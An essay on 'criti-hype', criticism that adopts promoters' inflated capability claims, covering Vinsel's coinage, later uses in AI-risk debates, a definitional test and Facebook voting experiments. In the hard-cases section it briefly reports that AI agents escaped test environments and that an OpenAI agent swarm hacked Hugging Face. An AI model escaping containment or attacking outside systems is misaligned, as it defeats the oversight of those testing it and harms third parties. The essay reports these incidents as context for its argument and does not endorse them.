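# Criti-hype: how critics can inflate the technologies they oppose

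## Where the term comes from

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts its promoters' exaggerated claims but presents them as threats instead of promises. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in a February 2021 essay. Suppose a company announces that its software can read people's emotions from their faces, and a critic warns that nobody will be able to hide their feelings. If the software doesn't work, the critic has frightened people with a power that doesn't exist and advertised the product. Writers have since applied the word to criticism of social media, self-driving cars and, above all, artificial intelligence, where it is now a common reply to people who warn that AI could end humanity.

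The charge of criti-hype combines the accusations that a frightening claim is false, that it came from the industry, and that repeating it helps the industry. One of these can be true without the others. A company sometimes tells the truth about its product, critics can reach false conclusions on their own, and a false alarm can drive away a company's customers or attract regulators.

### Hype

Hype, in the ordinary sense, is promotion that claims more for a technology than the evidence supports. A booster is someone who promotes a technology this way, whether from self-interest or conviction. New technologies attract hype because their makers need money, staff and customers before the technology works, so they have to promote what they imagine it will do. The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives an example in *Wishful Worries*, an essay from about 2022 on his blog, The Technium. In the early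 1990s, AT&T ran television commercials showing digital services it could not yet offer, with the refrain "You Will". Kelly thinks some hype is unavoidable, since nobody creates a complicated thing without imagining it in detail and getting others to believe in it. He considers hype inappropriate when it goes far beyond anything the makers have built or could build, but concedes that this is often clear only in retrospect.

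That concession makes it hard to sort claims into hype and fact as they appear, because a claim can go beyond today's evidence and still come true.

This kind of doubt is useful to a technology's promoters. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes how hype presents a technological change as desirable and inevitable, and suggests that the chance to join in is about to vanish. Investors then commit money for fear of missing out. Venture capitalists, who fund unprofitable companies on the chance of explosive growth, are especially open to such appeals. Vagueness also helps promoters. A failed insulin product is hard to explain away because insulin has a definite job, but promoters of a technology that might do almost anything can answer each disappointment with a new promise. Having something to photograph helps too. In the 1980s, industrial robots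 dominated public discussion of automation, while programmable logic controllers, the plain devices that run much factory machinery and arguably mattered more, went largely unnoticed.

In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, drew this familiar pattern as a curve. On her "hype cycle", expectations shoot up, collapse and then settle at a realistic level. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that scholars have found the curve simplistic, and adds a kind of hype that doesn't fit it, called "deep hype". Deep hype promises civilisational change so far in the future that nobody can check the promise now, so the excitement can last much longer than usual. The example is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Threats set equally far in the future are just as hard to check.

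*Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, a 2026 position paper by Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues, argues that hype should be defined more broadly than exaggeration, because it also steers funding and narrows the range of futures that people take seriously. On that view, even an accurate claim can do damage by crowding out everything else, which is part of the complaint about criti-hype.

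### Vinsel's complaint

Vinsel works in Virginia Tech's department of science, technology and society, a field that studies how technologies and social life shape each other. In September 2020 he and the historian Andrew Russell had published a book arguing that the pursuit of novelty takes resources away from the duller work of maintenance and repair. He posted his essay on criticism, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype", on Medium. This account relies on writers who quote the essay for its argument, chiefly on the long extract in Doug Belshaw's blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. The post's title is Vinsel's own description of the term.

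Vinsel starts with the news, where entrepreneurs, start-up publicists and other boosters, such as Elon Musk, keep announcing that some technology is about to transform society. His examples include AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering, the "sharing economy" and cryptocurrencies. Boosters emphasize the benefits. Vinsel had begun to be bothered by critics who accept the same picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers, as if they take start-ups' press releases and "cover them with hellscapes". He defines criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

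Critics feed on hype when they borrow their picture of the technology from its promoters, and they feed it when their warnings lead more people to believe that picture. They borrow a capability claim, which is a statement about what the technology can do, separate from any judgment of whether that would be good or bad. Critics dispute the promoters' judgment, often fiercely, but accept the capability claim without checking it. A reader who follows the dispute may end up undecided about whether the technology is good but quite sure that it works.

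Vinsel also criticized university researchers. He wrote that since at least the 1990s they had won significant grants from public and private bodies to study the social, political and moral aspects of successive waves of "emerging technologies". Many of them, though "certainly not all", had repeated and even amplified the most dramatic forecasts of the executives and scientists building the technology. At worst, they recast sensational claims as "risks". He called such people "the professional concern trolls of technoculture". A concern troll is someone whose expressed worry is not quite sincere.

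A grant programme on the ethics of an emerging technology exists because somebody persuaded a funder that the technology will matter. A researcher who concludes that it will probably come to little weakens the case for continuing the programme, which would give researchers an incentive to avoid that conclusion. Kelly makes a similar observation about whole academic departments that study the ethics of engineering human beings, including cloning, when there are no human clones to study.

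Still, this argument is about motive and selection, so it can't settle whether any particular forecast is wrong. Funders also pay for research on the risks of technologies that do arrive, and some risks are best studied before the technology arrives. In the extract, Vinsel makes the accusation in general terms and leaves the cases for later in the essay. The extract alone therefore gives grounds for suspicion about a line of work, but it doesn't show how many researchers did this or how much they changed public belief.

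### Wishful worries and actual agonies

Vinsel's term usually appears alongside two from the historian David Brock, "wishful worries" and "actual agonies." Brock used them in a 2019 essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* on commercial content moderation, the paid work of screening what people post online. Wishful worries are dramatic imagined problems that draw attention away from actual agonies, the harms people suffer now. A reading list from SuperHi, an online school, repeats Brock's three examples of wishful worries: what the right universal basic income will be once robots and AI do all the work, how we will fight boredom when biotechnology has greatly lengthened our lives, and what ethical dilemmas will follow when implants in the nervous system turn some of us into superheroes.

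Each question assumes a booster's success. Kelly, who uses the phrase without naming Brock, explains the adjective by saying that the critics worry about something the inventors wish were true.

Maanas Sharma applies the distinction to law in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), which is about "Impossible AI", systems sold to do things that no system could do. Sharma treats emotion recognition as a leading case, since research has not supported the idea that everyone's face shows a given feeling in the same way. The US senator Jeff Merkley had voiced the concern that governments could use such software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Sharma argues that legislators who share this concern might forbid police to use emotion recognition at protests, but leave employers free to screen job applicants with it and detectives free to use it in interview rooms. Such a ban would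 also lend official support to the makers' claim that the product works.

Sharma holds up the campaign over the European Union's AI Act as a model. Early drafts focused on mass emotional manipulation, which Sharma considers a wishful worry. Civil society groups brought the discussion back to the lack of scientific basis for emotion recognition and the harm already occurring. The final law bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with an exemption for criminal investigations.

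The example is persuasive about what a rule should target, but it gives weaker support to the claim that alarm helps sales, which Sharma infers and does not measure. Merkley also identified a possible harm, though his account of how it would happen was doubtful. Police who trust a useless machine can still arrest the people it picks out, so a dissident has reason to fear it whether or not it can read a face.

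Which of Brock's terms fits a worry also depends on the date. Kelly wrote in 2022 that there was no evidence at all of job losses from AI, and that nobody anywhere had lost a job to it. SuperHi's list, which draws on reports from 2023, counts Chinese video game illustrators losing work to AI as a genuine harm, but still classes the wilder predictions about automation as wishful worries. Kelly thought the AI that people feared would come eventually, but he objected to writing laws before anyone had evidence of how it behaved. Calling a worry wishful therefore means that nothing yet shows the harm, and perhaps that the worry takes attention that present victims need, but the harm could still come.

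### The people who face the charge

The charge is made against two quite different groups of AI critics. One group warns of existential risk from AI, meaning the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its members commonly argue that developers may build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to give those systems dependable goals or stop them when they go wrong. Many work outside the industry, but some work for AI companies. Jones (2026), for example, reports with some scorn in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gives a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years.

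The other group, AI-ethics critics, worries mainly about present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, worker exploitation and false information. Two of its best-known members, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, regard talk of an AI apocalypse as the industry's own story. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) call "doomers" and boosters "two sides of the same coin". But these critics can also commit criti-hype by describing a product as all-seeing or irresistible to condemn it. The scholars and journalists Vinsel complained about in 2021 look more like this group than like engineers who fear their own machines.

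### How the word spread

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology policy campaigner, took up the word within days. In *Criti-Hype*, a post on his blog Pluralistic dated 2 February 2021, he applied it to critics who believe advertising companies' boasts about changing minds. He had already made this argument at length about Facebook and its rivals. He also applied the word to people who worry about how a self-driving car should choose between victims in a crash, as though such cars could reliably make such fine judgments.

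Doctorow also broadened the term to cover insiders. Vinsel's extract is about outsiders who believe the boosters' story. Doctorow began with the technologist who confesses to being an evil genius in order to be thought a genius, and with AI scientists who announce that their work is about to cause mass unemployment. He wrote that they seem to confess to a sin while overpromising on their product. His proposed remedy, learning what the technology can and cannot do, suits both cases. But the accusations are quite different, since the outsiders are accused of believing a sales pitch and the insiders of making one.

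Cory Doctorow used the term again in 2022. In *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, on his blog Pluralistic, he accused Barack Obama of criti-hype for a speech at Stanford University in which Obama blamed "the algorithm" for conspiratorial thinking.

Generative AI gave the term a much larger audience. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in April 2023 Jeremy Hsu of *New Scientist* asked Vinsel about the excitement. Vinsel told him that technology bubbles create a great deal of emotional energy, both excitement and fear, "but they are bad information environments". According to the surrounding passage, which a quotations blog reproduces under the heading *Technology bubbles create a lot of emotional energy* (2023), OpenAI had declined to disclose how its new model GPT-4 worked, citing competition and safety, so outsiders had trouble judging what it could do. Hsu then paraphrased criti-hype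 as taking companies' most sensational claims at face value and turning them into hypothetical risks. Secrecy makes an accusation of criti-hype more tempting but also harder to judge, because a sceptic outside the company knows no more about the model than an alarmist does.

Two months later Vinsel was a guest on Cyber, VICE's technology podcast. *Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all* (2023), a notice of the episode on the site of his university, Virginia Tech, gives the date as 20 June. Three weeks earlier, AI company leaders and researchers had signed a public statement that compared the danger of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. In its introduction, VICE called criti-hype "a kind of techno doomerism", admitted that its own technology desk was often fond of it, and said that predictions of ruin are what people tell you "when they're selling something". This wording,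 which is VICE's and not Vinsel's, moves the suspicion from the critics to the sellers, as Doctorow had.

By September 2026 that had become the prominent use. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and a burst of commentary followed. Richard Seymour's reply in Jacobin, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), has "criti-hype" in its web address and presents the insiders' warnings as a bid for investment. Suspicion of such warnings had probably spread further than the term, as others made related complaints in their own words. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. In Slovenia, Gregor Kocijančič wrote in *Prazne obljube pogube* ("Empty promises of doom", Mladina, 2026) that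 calls to slow AI down did not come from the altruism of technology magnates.

Jones, a freelance writer, redefined criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech" in an October piece on the site of the British campaign Pull the Plug. His definition excludes a professor who wins a grant by inflating the dangers of gene editing, since the professor isn't criticising their own product, although Vinsel complained of exactly that conduct. Jones also requires the speaker to intend to promote the technology, whereas Vinsel's definition depends on what a critic borrows and what effect the criticism has. To accuse someone like Coxon, who gave up his job to issue the warning, of criti-hype in Jones's sense, an accuser has to show that he meant to promote the technology.

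## What counts as criti-hype and what does not

Vinsel and Jones would disagree about whether many warnings are criti-hype, so the word needs a more exact definition. A piece of criticism is criti-hype if it meets four conditions:

1. The speaker condemns the technology.
2. The criticism rests on a capability claim that the speaker took from the technology's promoters.
3. The claim goes beyond the evidence available at the time.
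4. Repeating the claim gives it more credit or attention.

An invented example shows how the conditions work. A company sells QuitSense, a program it says can tell which employees are about to resign. A newspaper columnist writes: "QuitSense knows you are going to resign before you do, and soon nobody will be able to look for a better job in secret."

The columnist's sentence meets all four conditions for criti-hype. She is condemning QuitSense. Her complaint depends on a claim from the company's brochure about what the program can do, because job hunters can keep their secret if it doesn't work. The only evidence for that claim is a test the company ran on one customer's old records. She also states the claim as fact, in a newspaper that employers read. If her sentence failed one of these conditions, it might still be mistaken or unfair, but it wouldn't be criti-hype.

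### How much of this is Vinsel's

The first two conditions stay close to Vinsel's own words. In the extract in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, he describes critics who "invert boosters' messages" and calls their writing parasitic on hype. But his idea is looser than a test of capability claims, because the boosters he describes promise "massive societal shifts", which depend on how many people use a technology as well as on what it can do. Limiting the test to capability claims makes it easier to apply, since anyone with the data can check whether a program predicts resignations.

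The limit also excludes some of Vinsel's likely targets. In *Start Where the Pain Is*, published in Critical Studies of Education & Technology, Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University, discusses a 2024 essay by Vinsel. He admits that he has been tempted to attack brain-wave headbands in classrooms without checking whether schools use them, which they hardly do. He also recalls the many pandemic-era articles against online proctoring, software that monitors students while they take exams. Selwyn thinks the software was egregious in the few universities that used it, but most never did. A critic could have been right about what the software did but wrong to imply that it was everywhere. The four conditions don't cover this kind of exaggeration.

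It can be hard to show that a critic borrowed a claim. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses a commentator named Wiblin of repeating AI companies' advertising, partly because he gives no source for an estimate of "hundreds of billions of dollars" in revenue. A missing source is a good reason to ask where a number came from, but it doesn't show that the number came from advertising.

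Two later papers misquote Vinsel's phrase "feeds and feeds on" in a helpful way. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) has "needs and feeds on", and Sharma also has "needs". Criticism that needs hype would fail without it, which suggests that we can check whether a criticism rests on a capability claim by removing the claim and seeing what is left. Removing it from the columnist's argument leaves no criticism.

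The evidence condition is mostly a reconstruction. Vinsel describes hype as "the most dramatic promotional claims of future change", and a dramatic claim can be true. He clearly thinks the claims are inflated, and he supports the condition more directly in a later essay. Petit Fours' *On curiosity, critical affects, and AIxHealth* (2025) quotes a passage from it in which he wrote that criticism is compelling only if it starts from "a realistic picture of the way the world is". Neither passage sets a standard of evidence.

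*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks support from experiment or rigorous theory. The experiments must be well designed and reproducible, and their results must hold outside the original setting. Under this definition, many true statements about new products would count as hype until somebody ran a proper study. A columnist can't be expected to meet that standard, but she can at least find out whether anyone other than the seller has checked the claim.

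The fourth condition has firmer support in Vinsel, who wrote that researchers "reproduced and even increased" hype, but it excludes very little. Selwyn argues that sustained attention from critics is enough to perpetuate hype, because many education technology firms care less about building a product than about making the idea of it attractive to investors. Almost any published criticism attracts some attention. The condition is useful mainly because it doesn't require the company to make money from the criticism, which would need separate evidence.

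### Self-interest

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* also gives the critics a motive. In its summary of Vinsel, critics hype a technology "as a way of inflating the perception of their dangers". Vinsel did suspect motives. He chose the name "criti-hype" over "hype-o-crit", which he thought was often more accurate, because it was less mean. But he introduced his remark about professional concern trolls with "at the worst", which suggests that he was describing only the worst offenders.

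Vinsel's wording is one reason to leave self-interest out of the definition, but a better one is that a claim has the same effect whatever the critic's motive. Suppose two columnists publish the same sentence about QuitSense, one hoping for a book contract and the other afraid for her friends. Their readers form the same false belief, and the company gets the same free advertisement. A definition that required self-interest would not cover the frightened columnist, who may well be the more convincing of the two. Anyone making the charge would also have to guess at the writer's motives.

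Self-interest makes criti-hype worse. Vinsel complained about grants, and Selwyn also mentions citations and book contracts. A critic who wants these rewards has more reason to keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. She also deserves more blame if she suspects it is false.

Criti-hype without a motive still needs its own name because, unlike an ordinary mistake, it comes from trusting the people the critic set out to oppose, and it helps promote their claims. Other critics can make the same mistake whatever their motives.

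### False alarms and moral panics

Many exaggerated fears do not come from a technology's promoters. Skip Daly, a Nevada legislator, proposed a ban on all implanted microchips, including voluntary ones, because of fears about tracking that *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* calls unfounded. A company that sells implants has no reason to advertise that strangers can track its customers, so Daly probably did not get the idea from its marketing, and his proposal looks like a simple false alarm. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Leigh Phillips, 2026) lists another false alarm, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create black holes that swallowed the Earth. Nobody was promoting the collider by claiming it could do this.

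The two faults need different remedies. The collider's physicists could answer the false alarm because they understood the machine and hadn't caused the fear. The makers of QuitSense can't correct the columnist in the same way, since she got her mistake from them.

In a moral panic, much of a society becomes more alarmed about a group or activity than the harm warrants. The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea in a 1972 book about the British reaction to mods and rockers, two rival youth subcultures. He called the people blamed in a moral panic "folk devils". *Social media and moral panics* (Walsh, 2020) describes "techno-panics" over new media, from penny dreadfuls and pinball to comic books and social media, in which adults treat young people as both endangered and dangerous.

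A moral panic requires many people, whereas one columnist can write criti-hype. Unlike criti-hype, a panic also doesn't have to draw on a promoter's boasts. In the panic over comic books, for example, publishers did not advertise that their products turned children into criminals. Criti-hype and moral panic can still overlap if newspapers base a panic about teenagers on a company's claims that its product is irresistible.

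*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites research on "privacy panic cycles", in which people objected to new technologies, from early portable cameras to drones, and then got used to them. People also get used to real losses, so the end of a panic doesn't show whether it was justified.

### The prodigal techbro

Criti-hype also overlaps with the "prodigal techbro", a character described in The Conversationalist (2020) by Maria Farrell, a writer who has long worked on digital rights. The name comes from the biblical parable of the prodigal son, who wastes his inheritance, falls into poverty and goes home ashamed. His father holds a feast for him, which annoys the brother who stayed and worked. Farrell's techbro is an executive who leaves a big technology company, declares it toxic and moves smoothly on to opinion pieces, think tank funding and book deals. Unlike the son, he shows no remorse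 and loses no status. Activists who saw the problem years earlier, such as Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, get far less attention. Farrell also thinks these men limit the remedies that people consider, since they would rather restore the founders' good intentions than change the industry's structure.

She doesn't accuse them of exaggerating what the technology can do. She was glad that Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor, had testified to Congress about the company. She also welcomed the work of Tristan Harris, formerly of Google, in exposing its "mind-hacking tricks", a claim about the technology's power that she doesn't challenge.

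One of Farrell's examples shows how the two ideas differ. Ross Lajeunesse, once Google's chief lobbyist in Asia, left over the company's censored search engine for China and over homophobic, sexist and racist practices at work. He fits her description, but those complaints aren't criti-hype, because he could make them without crediting Google with extraordinary powers.

That September, in *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020), Farrell again complained about who gets to speak. She objected that *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media, gave the leading role to the people who had caused the trouble.

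Cory Doctorow (2021) connected criti-hype with the prodigal techbro in *Facebook thrives on criticism of "disinformation"*. His techbro claims to be a wizard of mind control who "doesn't disclaim his magical powers" but promises to use them for good. He spreads an inflated claim about what the technology can do because he boasts while he repents, whereas Farrell's original character could repent without boasting.

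### When the promoter does the warning

Jones uses "criti-hype" to mean "hyperbolic self-criticism" by people who still promote the technology, unlike Doctorow's wizard, who has become a critic of it. Jones complains that journalists repeat these promoters' alarming figures without asking for evidence.

The four conditions don't fit such a speaker. An executive can't borrow a claim from the promoters when he is one of them, and it is doubtful that he condemns a product he keeps building. If he exaggerates its dangers to make it seem impressive, that is ordinary hype, even though he is making a threat instead of a promise. A journalist who believes him and attacks the company because of what he said comes much closer to Vinsel's meaning. The possible cases of criti-hype in Jones's essay, in the original sense, are therefore the reporters and not the executives.

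Jones, too, uses the word without denying all danger. He calls the threat from AI "very real" and says that rogue systems could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure. He complains that constant exaggeration makes these risks harder to take seriously.

Others have changed the meaning in different ways. Seymour, in Jacobin, also applies the word to the industry's warnings about its own product, but unlike Jones he accepts that the Anthropic researchers who gave those warnings spoke in good faith. Phillips, who thinks the left dismisses AI risk too quickly, describes criti-hype as criticism that wildly exaggerates a technology's power, "thereby benefiting Big Tech". This makes the benefit to the companies part of the definition and leaves out where the critic got the claim.

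The evidence needed to accuse someone of criti-hype depends on the sense of the word. In Jones's sense, the accuser has to prove intent, while under Phillips's wording they have to prove that the companies gained. In Vinsel's sense, they have to trace the critic's belief back to the promoters. It would be clearer to call the executive's version "frightening hype" and keep "criti-hype" for critics.

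### Hard cases

Phillips reminds readers that the wolves in the story of the boy who cried wolf are real. An alarm may be criti-hype even if it proves true. If the columnist had seen an independent test of QuitSense, she was right to warn people and her sentence wasn't criti-hype. If she had seen only the brochure, it was criti-hype that happened to be true. A product could also cause the predicted harm without working, as it can when police trust a useless face reader. If employers refused to promote anyone with a high score, workers would be afraid to look for other jobs, much as she predicted, even if the scores were no better than guesses. Her warning might even have done them some good, so criti-hype isn't the worst fault a critic can have.

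Suppose QuitSense can't predict resignations in 2026 but a new version can in 2029. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* defines AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. By that definition, "it can" was hype in 2026, but "it will in three years" was not, even if the person who said it was guessing. Under the evidence condition, both claims went too far if nobody had good grounds for them in 2026. The evidence condition is the better rule for criticism because critics have to write without knowing what will happen. It also applies to sceptics, who go beyond the evidence if they declare in 2026 that such a program is impossible. Once good tests show that the program works, the columnist can repeat her original claim without committing criti-hype.

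Some critics reach alarming conclusions through their own reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine could become very capable without acquiring the goals its designers wanted. Seymour calls the resulting fear of extinction a fantasy, but he traces it to Bostrom and says that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. Someone convinced by Bostrom's reasoning hasn't borrowed the idea from promoters, even if a chief executive now says the same thing. If that reasoning is bad, the result is a false alarm rather than criti-hype.

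A writer can also take the argument from Bostrom and the date from a company's forecast. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that people worried about AI catastrophe deny that their case ever depended on artificial general intelligence being close. If they are right, they can drop the forecast and keep the argument, unlike a writer who is alarmed only about next year.

LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* points out that Peter Thiel, a technology billionaire, financed the think tank of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI will kill everyone. This funding is a reason to look carefully at Yudkowsky's interests, but it doesn't show that he got his argument from the industry.

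The title of Yudkowsky's latest book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, so it leaves open whether anyone is close to building it. A critic who tells a company "if your product does what you say, it should be banned" likewise makes no claim about what the product does. The company then has to accept the ban, admit that the product doesn't work or explain why such a product would be harmless. This isn't criti-hype as long as the audience remembers the "if". A speaker who mentions it once and then describes the consequences for an hour will probably leave people believing that the product does what the company says.

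Lawmakers can also forget that the software may not work, which was part of Sharma's objection to rules that assume emotion-recognition software does. A safer argument is that employers shouldn't have that kind of knowledge about their staff if QuitSense works, and will be punishing people more or less at random if it doesn't.

Insiders are harder to judge. An engineer who has watched QuitSense identify departing workers in unpublished trials is reporting what she saw, while a salesman at the same company who has read only the brochure is repeating its claim. Outsiders often can't tell which they are hearing and can't inspect the trials, so they may have to leave the question open. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that the fears of people building AI were "not a marketing stunt". His resignation is evidence that he was sincere, but it can't show what the systems will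 be able to do.

Some of what critics learn from companies, however, is an admission rather than a boast. Phillips describes how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had also escaped during tests. Although such admissions come from promoters, they describe real events, and a critic can fairly cite them if she claims no more than the incidents support.

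Criticism of a tool that harms people because it fails should be the easiest to distinguish from criti-hype. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* cites research showing that many systems labeled "intelligent" in public agencies are simple models with hand-written rules. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* warns that inaccurate systems can harm the public and worsen social biases. A critic who says that QuitSense picks out the wrong people contradicts its promoters rather than repeating their claims. She can still undermine this criticism by also calling the program all-knowing in the same piece.

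### Rewriting the sentence

The columnist can keep most of her complaint. Critical EdTech's *Talking about AI* (2026) advises people to be specific about which AI they mean and exactly how it is being used, partly because developers sometimes call a product AI when it contains none. So she looks into QuitSense and finds a formula that adds up points for lateness, long commutes and requests for leave. She also finds two supermarket chains that use it. Her new version reads:

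"The makers of QuitSense say their points formula can tell who is about to resign, but nobody outside the company has tested it. Two supermarket chains already refuse training to staff with high scores, so a worker who never planned to resign can miss a promotion."

She still condemns the product, but she now attributes the capability claim to the company and tells readers that it is untested. Her complaint no longer depends on that claim, because the supermarkets refuse the training whether or not the scores are right. She can support what she says about the supermarkets by asking their managers and staff. The article still brings QuitSense some attention, but it gives an employer less reason to buy the product. If an independent test later shows that the formula works, she will have to rewrite the end of her second sentence, and she can then complain about the loss of privacy as well.

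## The first target: social media as mind control

Criti-hype first became a common accusation in arguments about Facebook, whose critics said it could steer what billions of people believed and did. Facebook has let academics run trials on tens of millions of its users, so there is real evidence about what it can do, whereas the fictional makers of QuitSense had only one private test to support their claim.

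### What the critics claimed

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard, made the most influential version of the claim in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Rob Lucas sets out her argument in New Left Review. Google at first used search records to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash its investors wanted a profit, so it began using the records to predict which advertisements people would respond to, and charging advertisers for this. A company that sells predictions does better if people behave predictably, and Zuboff thinks this pushed the industry from watching people to shaping what they do. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a mobile game that sent players to businesses that had paid for the visits. She concludes that the struggle for power now depends on "the hidden facts of automated engineered behaviour modification" and no longer on class.

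Tristan Harris, the former Google employee whose work Farrell welcomed, said more bluntly in a 2018 television interview that the technology companies had unleashed a "civilization-scale mind control machine". The podcast episode *Cory Doctorow on the True Dangers of Surveillance Capitalism*, from Machines Like Us, includes the clip. Harris added that the companies didn't even know what thoughts the machine was pushing into people's minds, which makes "control" a questionable description.

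Harris is also the central figure of *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix film released in September 2020. Loeb's *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers* describes the film as a mix of interviews with former industry employees and scenes about a fictional family. One actor plays three computer programs, responsible for engagement, growth and advertising, which scheme to keep a teenager called Ben on his phone. Ben starts watching conspiracy videos and is eventually arrested at a rally. Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity* recalls that an interviewer later asked Harris whether it was misleading to portray these systems as three men standing in a room. He replied that he was a subject of the film, not its director.

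The film combines the claim that companies are good at keeping people on their phones with the claim that companies can change what people believe. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the second, because someone can waste a whole evening on Facebook without changing their opinions.

### Doctorow's reply

Cory Doctorow answered Zuboff in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, a short book published in August 2020, months before Vinsel introduced the word criti-hype. In a summary on Boing Boing (2020), he wrote that he shared her alarm about the companies' influence but thought her explanation gave them "far too much credit". He didn't believe they had built a "mind-control ray" to sell fidget spinners, or that political consultants had then hijacked it to turn people into racists.

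In his September 2021 post on disinformation, Doctorow starts with Facebook's claim to advertisers that its data and machine learning can get past people's critical faculties and make them buy things. Facebook's critics say the same methods get false political stories past those faculties. The critics therefore assume that the product works and that advertisers are getting their money's worth.

The same critics also say that Facebook lies all the time, and he agrees. He accuses online advertising companies of charging for advertisements that nobody sees and of faking the size of their audiences. He argues that it would be bizarre if Facebook told the truth only when it boasted about how well its advertising worked.

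Doctorow then explains why Facebook can tolerate the criticism. The company doesn't want a reputation for brainwashing people, but it would prefer that to a reputation for selling useless advertising to gullible executives. He quotes Peter Thiel, then on Facebook's board: "I'd rather be seen as evil than incompetent."

Doctorow was building on an essay that the journalist Joseph Bernstein published in *Harper's* that September. In a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Most Information About Disinformation Is Misinformation*, Bernstein asks how Facebook could promise advertisers an audience open to persuasion and also claim that its content persuades nobody. He thinks Facebook's strongest critics damaged its reputation for civic goodwill but improved its reputation for competence.

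The opening of Bernstein's essay, reprinted in History News Network's *Selling the Story of Disinformation*, discusses an older example, Vance Packard's 1957 bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders*. Packard alarmed Americans with stories of advertisers using psychology to manipulate shoppers. He relied on what the industry's own researchers told him, and they wanted to look clairvoyant because, as Bernstein puts it, advertising is "targeted at consumers, but sold to businesses". Packard did admit late in the book that some of these researchers oversold themselves.

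This argument works well against anyone whose main evidence for Facebook's power is Facebook's sales pitch. It doesn't show that the pitch is false, since a company that habitually lies can still sell a product that works.

Doctorow's account of Facebook's motives is weaker. The company had closed internal transparency tools and given researchers bad data. Doctorow had assumed it was hiding how much disinformation it carried, but he came to suspect it was hiding how little its political advertising achieved. The secrecy fits either explanation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, also did not use the accusation about disinformation as free advertising at first. According to Techdirt, he disputed that disinformation on Facebook was a serious problem, and began apologising only after almost everyone attacked him for doing so.

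### The voting experiments

Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) tested Facebook's influence on voting in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, they randomly divided the adult American users who logged in into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their news feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and up to six photographs of friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,000 saw the message without the photographs, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

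People who saw the version with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The version without faces made no difference. The researchers estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 because a close friend had received it. They thought some of this second effect could have come from friends talking face to face. The total of 340,000 was about 0.14 percent of Americans old enough to vote.

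Doctorow used this experiment in his April 2022 Pluralistic post about Obama. He calculated that a gain of 0.39 percent would add about four voters to an average precinct of 1,100, and concluded that Facebook was "not very good at this mind-control business". He wrongly treated the 280,000 extra voters as the source of the 0.39 figure, which measures the direct effect, whereas the 280,000 were influenced through their friends. But he was right about mind control, because telling people that it is election day and that their friends have voted is ordinary peer pressure, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone switched candidates.

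He was wrong to dismiss such a small effect, though. He wrote that American elections aren't decided by margins of 0.39 percent, but Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, less than 0.01 percent of the votes cast there. At the rate measured in 2010, a company could gain a candidate 537 votes by showing the message only to about 138,000 of that candidate's supporters, even without counting any effect on their friends. Facebook showed the message to nearly everyone, but Lucas asks whether somebody could pay for "digital gerrymandering", and showing a turnout message only to one side would be a way to do it.

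Doctorow also expected the effect to fade as people got used to such messages. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a second trial, run during the 2012 presidential election with 15 million users who could be matched to voting records. This time some users got a banner at the top of the page, some got stories in their feed about friends who had voted, most got both, and a small group got neither. Turnout was 74.08 percent among people assigned to both and 73.91 percent among people assigned to neither, a gap that could easily be chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44, so the true effect may have been close to zero.

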